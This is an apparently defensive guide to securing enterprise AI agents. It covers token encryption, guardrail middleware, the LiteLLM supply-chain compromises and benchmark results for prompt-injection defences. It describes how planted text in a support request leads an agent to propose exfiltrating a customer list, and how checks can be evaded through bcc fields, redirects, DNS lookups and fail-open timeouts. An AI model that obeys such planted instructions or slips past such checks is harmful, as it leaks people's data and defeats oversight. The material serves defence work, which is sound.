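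Separate encryption keys have the same weakness. The vendor usually encrypts each customer's tokens with that customer's own key, then encrypts that key with a master key in a key management service. To use a token, the vendor's server first requests the unlocked customer key from the service. If one server can unlock all 1,000 customers' keys at any time, an intruder on that server can too. The design protects customers better if the service logs each request and limits how many customers' keys a server can unlock. An ordinary agent task needs one customer's key, so requests for 1,000 different keys in a minute should set off an alarm.

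With **customer-held encryption keys**, the master key stays in an account the customer controls. The vendor must send a request to that account each time it needs to unlock the tokens, and the customer can refuse. The customer therefore has its own record of the requests and can disconnect the vendor without waiting for the vendor's help desk.

The customer is also responsible for keeping the key available. If an administrator deletes it by mistake, the vendor can no longer read the stored tokens. Employees can replace the tokens by reconnecting their accounts, but the vendor may use the same key to encrypt search indexes or conversation history that nobody can recreate. Withdrawing the key doesn't cancel tokens that an intruder has already decrypted, so the customer still has to revoke those at Slack, Google or Microsoft.

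### What to ask about shared keys

| Question for the vendor | Acceptable answer | Answer that needs a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| When an employee asks for a file, whose permissions apply? | The employee's, checked by the service that holds the file. Any exception, such as a scheduled job, has its own restricted account. | "The agent respects your permissions." |
| How does the agent establish who is asking? | By the platform's fixed user ID, in channels, group messages, commands and buttons. | "Only approved users can talk to it." |
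| Do one person's or team's agents share logins, files or memory? | Not by default. An administrator can see each shared connection and remove it from one agent. | "Your agents work together seamlessly." |
| Which keys serve more than one customer? | A complete list, with what each key opens. No such key gives access to customers' messages or files. | "All customer data is logically separated." |
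| Who or what can decrypt our stored tokens? | A named service, with a key for this customer alone. The vendor logs each use and has an alert for bulk decryption. | "We use AES-256 encryption." |
| How long would a stolen token work, and would it work on another machine? | A lifetime in minutes or hours for each platform, how the vendor protects refresh tokens, and which platforms support binding. | "Tokens expire automatically." |
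| Do your MCP servers forward the tokens they receive? | No. Each obtains its own token for the next service, and the vendor can say whose authority that token carries. | "We are fully MCP-compliant." |
| Can you cut us off without affecting other customers? | Yes, within a stated time such as one hour, including revocation at each platform. The vendor has tested this and can give the date. | "We would rotate our keys." |

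A small vendor may not yet offer customer-held keys, and it can't bind tokens if the platform doesn't support it. Those gaps may be acceptable for an agent that reads only one project folder. A vague answer to the first question is a reason to stop, because an agent that applies the wrong person's permissions can expose a board paper even if nobody has stolen anything.

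## Guardrail middleware: one outbound request, step by step

An agent that uses the right person's permissions can still send that person's files to the wrong place. Guardrail middleware is software placed between an agent and the services it calls. It inspects each request and can allow, change, hold or block it. It mainly checks outbound requests, which send data or commands from the agent to another service, because stolen data has to leave through one of them.

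### One proposed email

Suppose Ines, a sales manager, asks a third-party agent in Slack to summarise the week's new support requests. One of the requests contains planted text, and after reading it the agent proposes to email the company's customer list to an outside address. So far, the model has produced only a proposal. The agent's program still has to turn it into a call to the mail service, and the middleware intercepts that call:

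1. It identifies the user and the agent. The call should carry Ines's fixed user ID, the agent's ID and the number of the run. This can be difficult in Slack, where OpenAI's workspace agents generally rely on shared connections because a run can't pause while each user signs in.
2. It parses the call, separating the tool's name ("send email") from the recipients, text and attachment. It has to read every field that can hold a recipient. In an example from Microsoft, a user asks an agent to email one customer. The agent's call has the customer's address in the "to" field and a stranger's in "bcc".
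3. It resolves the destination, which means finding out who will actually receive the data. An address at the company's own domain may be a mailing list with outside members.
4. It inspects the content. The attachment holds 6,200 names with phone numbers, postal addresses and contract values.
5. It checks where the data and the instruction came from. The record of the run shows that the agent read the customer database and text written by outsiders. Ines asked for a summary and never mentioned an email.
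6. It applies the company's policy to these facts.
7. It allows the email, removes part of it, holds it for a person to approve, or blocks it.
8. It logs the decision and the rule behind it, but not the 6,200 names.

A person who has to approve an email needs to see the full list of recipients, the number of customers and the request that started the run, not just "Send customers.csv?" Approval also loses its value if people have to give it too often. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through prompts without thinking.

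Blocking and reporting can fail separately. Microsoft warns that if an administrator hasn't connected a certain Microsoft 365 component, its Defender security product still blocks suspicious agent actions, but no alerts appear in the Defender portal. In that case, the company would be protected from Ines's email but wouldn't learn that someone had planted text in its support system.

### A short policy

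The policy below covers only email. The middleware works through it from top to bottom and stops at the first "allow", "hold" or "block".

```
approved = { printer.example: name, postal address }

for each email an agent proposes:
    if the user or the agent is unknown:          block
    if it contains a password or access key:      block
    if the middleware can't read part of it:      hold
    if every recipient is an employee:            allow

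    if it contains customer data:
        if any outside domain is not approved:    block
        if the run has read untrusted text:       hold
        remove columns not approved for the domain
        if more than 500 customers remain:        hold

    allow
```

The day before, Ines had asked the agent to send a guest list of 180 customers to the firm that prints the company's invitations. The agent had read only her message and a spreadsheet that the sales team had compiled. The policy treats the two emails differently:

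| Check | Guest list | Customer list |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | Known | Known |
| Passwords or keys | None | None |
| Unreadable parts | None | None |
| Recipient | `printer.example` | `outside.example` |
| Customer data | 180 customers | 6,200 customers |
| Approved domain | Yes | No, so the middleware blocks the email |
| Untrusted text in the run | None | Not checked |
| Columns | Phone numbers and contract values removed | Not checked |
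| Result | Sent with names and postal addresses | Blocked |

If the planted text had named an address at the printing firm, perhaps because the attacker had taken over a mailbox there, the email would have passed the domain check. The next rule would still have held the email, because the agent had read text from outside the company.

That rule is imprecise because the middleware tracks what the agent read before it proposed the email, but not which text led to the proposal. Once the agent has read anything a stranger wrote, the middleware holds every email that would send customer data outside the company. Strangers write almost everything a support agent reads, so someone would have to approve almost all such emails.

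The last line is the policy's weakest point because it allows any outside email in which the middleware hasn't detected customer data. If the middleware misses customer data in an email, that data leaks. A company could instead hold every email to a new outside domain for approval, but its sales staff would then have to approve the first reply to each prospective customer.

### Recognising data and destinations

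Pattern matching works well for text in a known format, such as access keys or payment card numbers, whose last digit is calculated from the others. Customers' names have no such format, but a rule could treat a file with 50 email addresses as a probable customer list. A conference programme might trigger that rule too. A more precise method compares the file with fingerprints of the company's real customer records.

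A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples. It might give Ines's attachment a score of 0.83 for "contains customer data", and the company decides which score is high enough to block. A lower threshold stops more leaks, but also more legitimate work. Classifiers cope better than patterns with unfamiliar wording, but it's hard to predict what they will miss. Microsoft's classifier, for example, missed the EchoLeak email.

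A destination allowlist can block a request without interpreting its content. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes "parameter constraints" that let an administrator make an email tool accept only recipients in an approved domain, or let a GitHub tool read only the company's own repositories. If a company approves a public file-sharing service, it also approves an attacker's account on that service, so an allowlist entry should name a specific account or folder where possible.

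Other rules use labels to track data from source to destination. When a tool returns the customer list, the middleware labels it "customer data", and it labels the support request "untrusted". Everything the model writes afterwards inherits both labels, because the middleware can't determine which input the model used. The labels therefore remain even if the model summarises the list or translates it into Finnish, changes that would prevent many patterns from matching. Harmless text gets the same labels, so the agent becomes more restricted the more it reads.

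ChatGPT has a related safeguard called Safe Url, which OpenAI says is meant to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way.

For web pages, the safeguard checks whether the exact address is already in an index of public pages, which OpenAI's crawler builds without access to users' conversations. A listed address is unlikely to contain a user's secret, so the agent can open it automatically. A link with "Project-Heron-12-May" at the end would fail the check because nobody has published it. The check doesn't need to recognise the project name as confidential, which is an advantage over patterns and classifiers. But a supplier's private order-tracking page would probably fail too. OpenAI points out that the check doesn't make a page's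 content trustworthy, so a public page can still contain planted instructions.

For most companies, an allowlist is the best first rule for actions with few legitimate recipients, such as sending customer data. Pattern matching can catch stray keys with little overhead. A classifier is most useful for content that neither method can handle.

### What the checks have to cover

Rules help only if the middleware receives the request in time and can read it. A buyer should ask for a demonstration of each of these:

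- **Redirects.** An approved site may forward a request to another site, which is one reason OpenAI gives for not relying on lists of trusted sites. The middleware has to check each new address before the agent's program contacts it.
- **DNS lookups.** SalesBleed sent data out through the lookup of a site's name, so a check made after the lookup is too late. The server that runs the agent should use a name service that refuses to look up unapproved names.
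- **Encoded content.** The middleware should unpack compressed files and decode common formats before it looks for customer data, including text inside documents and images. If it can't open an attachment, the policy above holds the email.
- **Running totals.** A limit of 500 customers per email should come with a limit per run and per day.
- **Later requests.** Link previews and file conversions can start after the agent has finished. The middleware therefore has to inspect links before the agent posts a message or saves a document.

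### Where the inspection can happen

| Place | What it can inspect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface, between the agent's program and the model | The prompt, including planted text, and the action the model proposes | Changes the program makes afterwards, and calls it makes without the model |
| Tool or MCP connection | The tool's name, the exact values sent and the data returned | The user's request and the planted text, unless the agent passes them on |
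| Network exit | The site contacted and the amount of data, plus the content if it can decrypt the traffic | Who asked and why, and all traffic from other companies' servers |
| Checkpoint offered by the agent platform | The fields the platform chooses to send | Agents and actions the platform doesn't submit |

The network exit would be a poor place to stop Ines's email, even if the company ran the agent on its own servers. The agent sends mail through Google or Microsoft, which the company has approved, and encryption hides the outside address. A firewall that checks only which site the agent contacts would let the customer list through. The network exit is more useful for blocking direct web requests and DNS lookups.

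The model interface provides the best evidence of what went wrong, because both the planted text and the proposed email pass through it. But the tool connection is usually the better place to enforce a rule, because it carries the values the mail service will act on. A company that can run middleware at both points should use the run number to link their records.

#### Microsoft's checkpoint

Copilot Studio can request a decision from an outside security service before each tool call. Microsoft (2026) describes its own Defender in this role, but customers can use another company's service or write their own. The service receives the user's message, recent chat, the results of earlier tool calls, the agent's stated reason for choosing the tool, and the values it would send. The service can therefore compare Ines's request with the proposed email and detect that the agent has just read a support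 request.

The service can only allow or block the whole call. Pangea, a security company that makes one such service, says that if a customer sets a redaction rule, the service reports the match but allows the request unchanged. The policy line that removes columns would therefore not work here. Ines's printer would also receive the phone numbers and contract values, and a customer that can't accept this would have to block the email.

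The checkpoint applies only to agents that use Copilot Studio's "generative orchestration", in which a model chooses the tools. Microsoft says the checkpoint skips older "classic" agents. Microsoft also warns that the outside service may process and store data in another region. A company that adds a checker shares its messages with another recipient, and has to ask that recipient the same questions about data residency and retention that it asks the agent's vendor.

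#### OpenAI's action constraints

In OpenAI's workspace agents, administrators can set parameter constraints for the whole workspace, and an agent's builder can add "action constraints" for that agent. According to OpenAI, the builder describes the limit in ordinary language, such as "only send email to our own domain", and the system turns it into a rule that the builder reviews before saving.

The review matters because a sentence can be vaguer than it seems. "Only email our own domain" should cover the "cc" and "bcc" fields, but OpenAI's published example for administrators mentions only the "to" field. The builder can test each field separately by entering an outside test address and trying to send a harmless message.

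Once the rule is in place, planted text can't override it. The model also receives administrators' constraints in advance, so it can explain to Ines why it can't send the list and suggest an alternative.

Action constraints limit the requests an agent can make to an app, but not the data the app returns. OpenAI describes a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". Another permitted search could still return an email that contains the word. Some services also let ChatGPT copy their data into a search index, and OpenAI notes that controls on live app actions don't necessarily restrict information from that copy. To keep a payroll file away from an agent, an administrator therefore has to remove the agent's access to it and exclude the file from the index.

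### Calls inside the vendor's cloud

A customer's middleware can inspect only the calls that pass through it. A third-party agent's requests usually go straight from the vendor's servers to other services, as they did in ShadowLeak, so middleware on the customer's network would never receive Ines's email.

Customers can still inspect calls to tools they host themselves. OpenAI lets customers keep an MCP server on their own network and run a small program there, called a tunnel client, that forwards ChatGPT's requests to the server. Middleware in front of the server can then check every call ChatGPT makes to it.

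The company could use this to control email by replacing ChatGPT's direct connection to Gmail with a "send email" tool on its own MCP server. Every email the agent sent would have to pass the policy, and the company would keep the Google token on its own server. However, the company would have to maintain the server, and agents couldn't send mail when it was down. The tunnel also doesn't cover the agent's web search or any app still connected directly.

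A buyer can turn the limitation into a contract term:

> The vendor sends every outbound request made for the customer through a checkpoint that the customer controls or that enforces the customer's rules before the request leaves. These requests include web fetches, name lookups, emails, chat posts, file conversions and calls to other agents. The vendor lists every exception in the contract and gives notice before adding one.

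Before signing, the customer should test whether the agent can bypass the middleware. The test is to have the agent open a page on the customer's own test site, send an email to a test mailbox and create a document with a link to the site. If the site or mailbox receives anything missing from the middleware's log, the agent can bypass the middleware.

Many vendors will refuse to route their traffic through a customer's system, because doing so makes their product slower and harder to support. A reasonable second choice is a destination allowlist that the customer sets and the vendor enforces, together with exportable logs. Logs alone are a poor substitute, because the email has usually been sent before anyone can read the log entry. If a vendor offers neither a checkpoint nor an allowlist, the customer should connect its agent only to data whose exposure it could tolerate.

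### When the middleware doesn't answer

If the middleware crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, the agent's program must either allow the request ("fail open") or block it ("fail closed").

Copilot Studio gives the outside checker one second to respond. According to Microsoft's developer guide, the agent then proceeds as if the answer were "allow". Microsoft's administrator guide describes a setting that can block the request instead, with "allow" as the default, but a note on the same page says the tool will run if no decision arrives within one second. Pangea writes that the configured setting applies. An administrator who chooses to block should therefore test the setting by connecting a trial agent to a checker set to respond after the one-second limit.

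A default of "allow" keeps agents working during short faults, and it does little harm for many actions, such as looking up a meeting room. But a checker is likely to need more time for a large attachment than for a one-line message, so the emails that most need inspection may be the most likely to go out unchecked.

Whether it is better to fail open or fail closed depends on the action. An agent can fail open when it reads ordinary internal pages, and the program should log that it skipped the check. It should fail closed when it sends data outside the company, changes permissions or deletes records. If agents send 2,000 outside emails a day and the checker misses its deadline for one in a thousand, two emails a day would have to wait for a second attempt or a person's approval, which is a small burden. During an outage of several hours, all outside emails would wait, so the company needs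 a second checker or enough people to approve urgent messages.

### LiteLLM: many keys in one product

Middleware often holds the credentials for the services behind it, so developers don't need to put a key in every program. A company can then replace a key, set a budget or cut off an agent in one place. But an intruder who gets into the middleware can reach every service it connects to.

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that sends requests to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other model providers through one interface. It can also connect agents to MCP tools and apply guardrails. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026.

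On 24 March, two such versions appeared on PyPI, the public library where developers download Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC and searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads, but automated systems can download the same package many times, so this isn't a count of victims. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was not affected because its component versions were fixed in advance.

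*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.

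The attacker used the owner's access to steal two engineers' tokens and change the release process. A release normally needed approval from a device in LiteLLM's office, but earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could make a release together. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other.

Version 1.107.0 appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI stopped offering it at 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the Docker images by 14:20. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the official images were affected this time, including those labelled "latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM had begun to sign its images after the March attack so that users could check where they came from. But its own release system built and signed the malicious version, so that check would probably not have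 caught it.

Singh (2026) reports in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. It stole passwords, cloud credentials and the model-provider keys in the gateway's database. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that, as of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

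LiteLLM also had ordinary security flaws. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. One flaw was in the guardrail feature that let administrators write their own checks as code. An intruder who had got past the login could use it to take full control of the server. In October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported further flaws and advised users to install the fix immediately.

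Companies still have a reason to use gateways, because without one the same keys would be stored in the settings of many separate programs, where they are harder to find and replace. A company can limit what an intruder gains by using a checker that only returns "allow" or "block", as in Copilot Studio, because it doesn't need the agent's Slack or Google tokens. An intruder could still read the sensitive text it handles, but couldn't use the checker to log in to those services. If the middleware must hold keys, each should have a narrow scope and a spending limit, and the company should practise replacing all of them in a day.

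The middleware's own outbound requests need an allowlist too. In both attacks, the malware sent its data to a domain that had "litellm" in its name but did not belong to the project. A gateway server usually needs to contact only a few model providers and company systems, so blocking all other destinations would probably have stopped the data from leaving, unless the malware could turn the block off.

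Choosing when to update is harder. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided both malicious releases, since each was available for less than three hours. But the same delay would have left it exposed for another day to the flaws Woollacott reported. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days for routine releases and install urgent security fixes as soon as someone has tested them on a separate machine that holds no real keys.

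## Tests of guardrails: what they stop and what they cost

A guardrail is useful only if it stops attacks without blocking too much ordinary work, and researchers have measured both. They have tested two main kinds of defence. Detectors flag text or proposed actions that look malicious, while data-flow designs restrict where information from an untrusted source can go, regardless of the model's output.

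### Ten defences on five models

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents running on five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents worked in simulated settings such as a bank, a travel site and a Slack workspace. Each attack planted instructions in something the agent had to read and an outsider could have written, such as an email or a hotel review. The researchers counted how often the agents carried out those instructions, and how many ordinary tasks they completed when not under attack.

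Some detectors did very well against a fixed, widely known attack text. PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection, stopped it every time on every model. But with PIGuard or a similar classifier from ProtectAI, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the classifiers also removed harmless text that the agents needed. Detectors are much less effective when attackers adapt their text to the defence. PIGuard's failure rate on GPT-4o-mini, for example, rose from 0% to 28%.

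Designs that limit the agent's actions worked better. CaMeL, a data-flow design, was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. Progent, which restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Some of the researchers had helped build several of the defences they tested, including PIGuard and ROPE, a data-flow design that did well.

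The wording of the user's request also mattered. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. When the user named the action, it succeeded at most 63.9% of the time. Detectors struggle with open-ended requests because a planted item on a to-do list can look like any other item. Employees can therefore reduce the risk a little by telling an agent what to do instead of asking it to follow a document.

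### AgentDojo and the price of a false alarm

*AutoDojo* extends *AgentDojo*, a test that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The researchers paired each task with the attacks that suited its setting, which produced 629 security tests. Ordinary program code checks the result, for example by looking for an email in the simulated outbox, because a language model acting as judge might also be misled by the planted text.

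The original tests included several simple defences. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates their results for GPT-4o on 76 of the tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier that looks for prompt injection | 7.9% | 42.1% |
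| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

After EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral suggested marking outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. In tests, this barely helped, and attacks still succeeded 40.2% of the time.

The classifier and the tool filter stopped about the same share of attacks, but the classifier caused many more ordinary tasks to fail. It stopped the whole run whenever it flagged anything, so a single false alarm made the task fail. The tool filter uses a model to select the tools needed for the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. If the request is to summarise some emails, the agent gets a tool for reading mail but none for sending it.

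A tool filter can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of Debenedetti and colleagues' tests. For example, a sales assistant that answers customers' emails must be able to send email, so the filter would leave the most useful tool available to an attacker. A filter also fails when the agent has to read something before it can tell which tools it needs.

### FIDES: hiding the text from the planner

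Middleware that labels untrusted data restricts an agent more the more it reads. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, gets around this by keeping the stranger's text away from the model that makes decisions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three emails, to go to a colleague on Slack:

1. A tool fetches the emails, and FIDES labels their text as untrusted.
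2. The main model, called the planner, receives a placeholder instead of the text.
3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever the placeholder stands for. FIDES stores the summary behind another placeholder, which is also untrusted.
4. The planner proposes to send the second placeholder to the colleague. It has chosen the tool and the recipient without reading a word of the emails.
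5. Ordinary program code checks the labels against the company's policy, inserts the summary and sends the message.

A planted instruction could still make the second model write an empty or false summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or start another action.

In some tasks, the planner's actions depend on what a message contains. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar entry for any meeting request, the planner has to check whether there is one. The second model can then return only yes or no, which gives an attacker very little influence over the planner.

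Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks and a tool filter let through 20. Without policy checks, FIDES let through 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening the placeholders. With policy checks, no attack broke the policy with either FIDES or an ordinary agent. The checks therefore provided the security, and the placeholders made the agent more useful under those checks.

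The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% with no checks to 50% with FIDES. Some of this loss was deliberate, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the placeholders. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, made fewer such mistakes, and using it raised completion in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

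Labelling untrusted data would be harder for a company than it was for the researchers, who were able to look up every field that AgentDojo's attacks could use and label it untrusted. In a real office, someone has to decide whether a calendar invitation, a file name or a customer's job title could contain an outsider's text. If that person wrongly marks a field as trusted, the checks won't stop an attack that arrives through it.

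### CaMeL and the cost of the last few attacks

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, also divides the work between models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) classifies it as a "Dual LLM" design, a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans from the user's request, and another, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted data. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from, to keep untrusted content out of actions that could do harm. FIDES is more selective than the original Dual LLM pattern because it hides only data that would make the planner's context less trusted.

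Estimates differ on how much CaMeL reduces the useful work an agent can do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss comparatively modest. In a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* presents a competing system and tested an adapted version of CaMeL, so the figure of 29 may be too low. But Ma and colleagues also found a large loss, so a buyer should expect a noticeable one and measure it.

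*SPA* (2026) tests an agent that makes a plan before it acts. In its most useful configuration, the agent let through only 4 of 949 attacks. Adding data-flow control stopped those four as well, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%. A company might accept that reduction for an agent that can make payments, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

Data-flow designs are also likely to cost more to run. Each time a second model reads a document for the planner, the company pays for another model call and the user waits longer.

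### Five attacks among 50,000 requests

Detectors have a further problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 requests a day, 5 of them malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Attacks caught: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75
- False alarms: 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500
- Share of alerts that are real: 4.75 ÷ 504.75 ≈ 0.9%

At two minutes per alert, someone would spend almost 17 hours a day reviewing them to find fewer than five attacks. For half the alerts to be real attacks, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500.

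If the detector stops the agent instead of alerting a person, a false alarm is more likely to interrupt a task that has more requests. At a false alarm rate of 1% per request, and assuming false alarms are independent, a task of 20 requests has an 82% chance of finishing without one (0.99^20).

An allowlist can reduce the number of requests the detector has to check. Suppose 48,000 of the requests go to approved destinations, and all five attacks try to send data elsewhere. The company could then run the detector on only the remaining 2,000 requests.

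The company could also narrow the agents' task, for example to answering existing customers and suppliers. If the agents then had a legitimate reason to contact a new destination only 40 times a day, the company could do without the detector and hold every request to an unapproved destination until a person checked it.

| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are real |
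|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all 50,000 requests | 4.75 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Detector on 2,000 requests to unapproved destinations | 4.75 | 20 | 19% |
| Narrower task, with every unapproved destination held | 5 | 40 | 11% |

Both alternatives assume that attackers don't use an approved destination. If one of the five attackers had taken over a supplier's mailbox, their request would have gone through unchecked. The company could catch some of these requests by also running the detector on large transfers to approved destinations.

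The share of alerts that are real also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If an attacker sent the company a wave of planted emails and 500 of the day's requests were malicious, the same detector would catch 475 of them and raise 495 false alarms, so almost half the alerts would be real. A detector that raises too many false alarms for everyday use may therefore be worth turning on during a known attack.

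### What a person can catch

Data-flow designs often need a person's approval too. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, point out that once an agent has read untrusted data, nothing it reads later can make its context trusted again. If the policy then blocks an email, someone with authority must approve it or a trusted program must clean the data. The agent can avoid the problem by reading risky material in a separate session, as long as only a restricted answer comes back.

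Besides the recipients and the size of the attachment, an approval screen should show where each part of the request came from. For the customer-list email from Ines's agent, it might read:

Ines asked the agent for a summary of this week's support requests, not for an email. The agent would send an email on her behalf to an outside address, which came from a support request by an unknown sender. It would attach the records of 6,200 customers from the customer database.

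The line about the recipient reveals the attack, but many approval screens would show only the address. The screen should also show whose authority the agent is using. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions the agent may take.

Each approval should cover one exact tool call, as Kravchenko and colleagues also recommend. If the agent then changes the recipient or the attachment, it has to ask again. A general permission to "send emails for the next hour" would also cover an email prompted by planted text ten minutes later.

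OpenAI, Costa and colleagues, and Kravchenko and colleagues all warn of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. These warnings don't measure how many harmful requests people approve.

A company can measure how well its own approvers catch harmful requests. It could tell them that some requests will be tests, then occasionally submit one that would send invented customer data to an outside mailbox the company controls. If they approve 20 out of 50 tests, the human check stops 60% of such requests. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and passes its alerts to those approvers, the company would stop only 57% of attacks. Staff who know about the tests may also be more careful than usual, so the true figures could be lower.

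Narrowing the agents' task should help too, since in the example above it leaves approvers with 45 requests a day instead of about 500.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that nobody can yet detect prompt injection reliably. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
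- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside

If an agent needs all three properties, either a person must approve its actions or the developer must provide another reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers changes such as deleting a record.

The obvious objection, as with the trifecta, is that useful office agents often need all three. Meta's own example, an assistant called Email-Bot, reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Meta suggests three ways to make it comply:

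| Property restricted | How Email-Bot would work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only mail from trusted senders | Help with messages from new customers |
| B | It has no access to private data | Almost everything an inbox assistant is for |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Speed, and replies to strangers without a check |

Most companies would have to choose the last option, which, for new customers, again depends on approval. Meta acknowledges that the rule will not suit some uses people want, such as background jobs where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

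The objection is correct for agents that must combine all three properties in a single step, but many tasks can be divided. Meta allows an agent to browse the web first and then access internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate outside the company and can't get it back. An agent could collect competitors' prices this way and then compare them with the company's own profit margins. A false price on a website might still mislead anyone who reads the comparison, but the margins would stay inside the company.

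A sales assistant can't work like this because its reply has to use private data, but the company can still limit each property. If the assistant can open only the record of the customer who wrote and reply only to the address in that record, a customer who plants instructions gets nothing but their own data.

### From laboratory rates to a company's risk

Recent models resist prompt injection far better than GPT-4o did in the early AgentDojo tests. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and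 Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in emails, web pages and other content succeeded against GPT-5.6 models 2.94% to 3.77% of the time.

In a public competition, human attackers succeeded at a similar rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%.

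These percentages don't measure a company's chance of a breach, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's figures. That chance also depends on how many people attack the company, how often they try and what the agent can reach. An outsider who can email an employee can usually do so more than once.

The success rate of a single attack does not reliably predict the rate after many attempts. VentureBeat reports tests of Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 in which a single attack on an agent that operated a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, at least one success would have been almost certain within 25 attempts. Attacks therefore probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so a company needs to know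 which kind of scenario its own agent resembles. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

A measured attack success rate of zero does not mean that every attack will fail. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. But someone chose the scenarios, and real attackers will try other things.

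A low attack success rate may also be due more to the model than to the guardrail. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any product would have looked effective. A vendor that quotes an attack success rate with its guardrail should therefore also give the rate without it, on the same model and tasks.

AgentDojo checks whether the agent completed the attacker's task in a simulated setting, so its results don't cover leaks through the link previews and images that a real chat platform loads afterwards.

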